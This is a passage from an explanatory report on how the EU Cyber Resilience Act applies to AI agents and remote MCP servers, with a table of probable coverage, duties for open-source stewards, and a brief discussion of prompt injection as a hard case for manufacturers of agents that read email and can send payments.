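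How far the Act covers agents depends mostly on where the software runs and whether someone makes money from it. The Commission published guidance on the Act's scope in July, which the law firm Orrick summarises in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance isn't legally binding. The summary doesn't discuss agents specifically, so the table applies the guidance's general rules to them.

| Software | Probable treatment |
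|---|---|
| Commercial agent that users install | Covered |
| Manufacturer's cloud service that the installed agent needs | Covered as part of the product |
| Agent that people use only through a browser | Generally not covered |
| Remote MCP server offered only as a service | Generally not covered |
| Free open-source agent that nobody monetises | Outside the manufacturer's duties |
| Commercial product that includes an open-source agent | Covered, and its manufacturer must check the components |

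The Act therefore probably doesn't cover many of the open remote servers that researchers have counted. It could do more for self-hosted agents, but it would mostly not apply to those that volunteers give away. Organisations that support open-source projects, called "stewards" in the Act, will have reporting duties from December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

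Prompt injection could be a difficult case for manufacturers. Orrick notes that they may sell a product only if they have dealt sufficiently with the remaining risks, and that they can't use cost or commercial strategy to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the available protections aren't enough, they may have to change what the product does. If a regulator applied this to an agent that reads strangers' emails and can send money, the manufacturer might have to remove one of those abilities or require approval for payments, even though no patch could make the model fully reliable.

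It is too early to measure the Act's effect, because the reporting duties are less than three months old and the main duties are a year away. The reports could eventually show how long manufacturers take to fix flaws that attackers are already using, but not how long users take to install the fixes, because the last reporting deadline runs from the day a fix becomes available.
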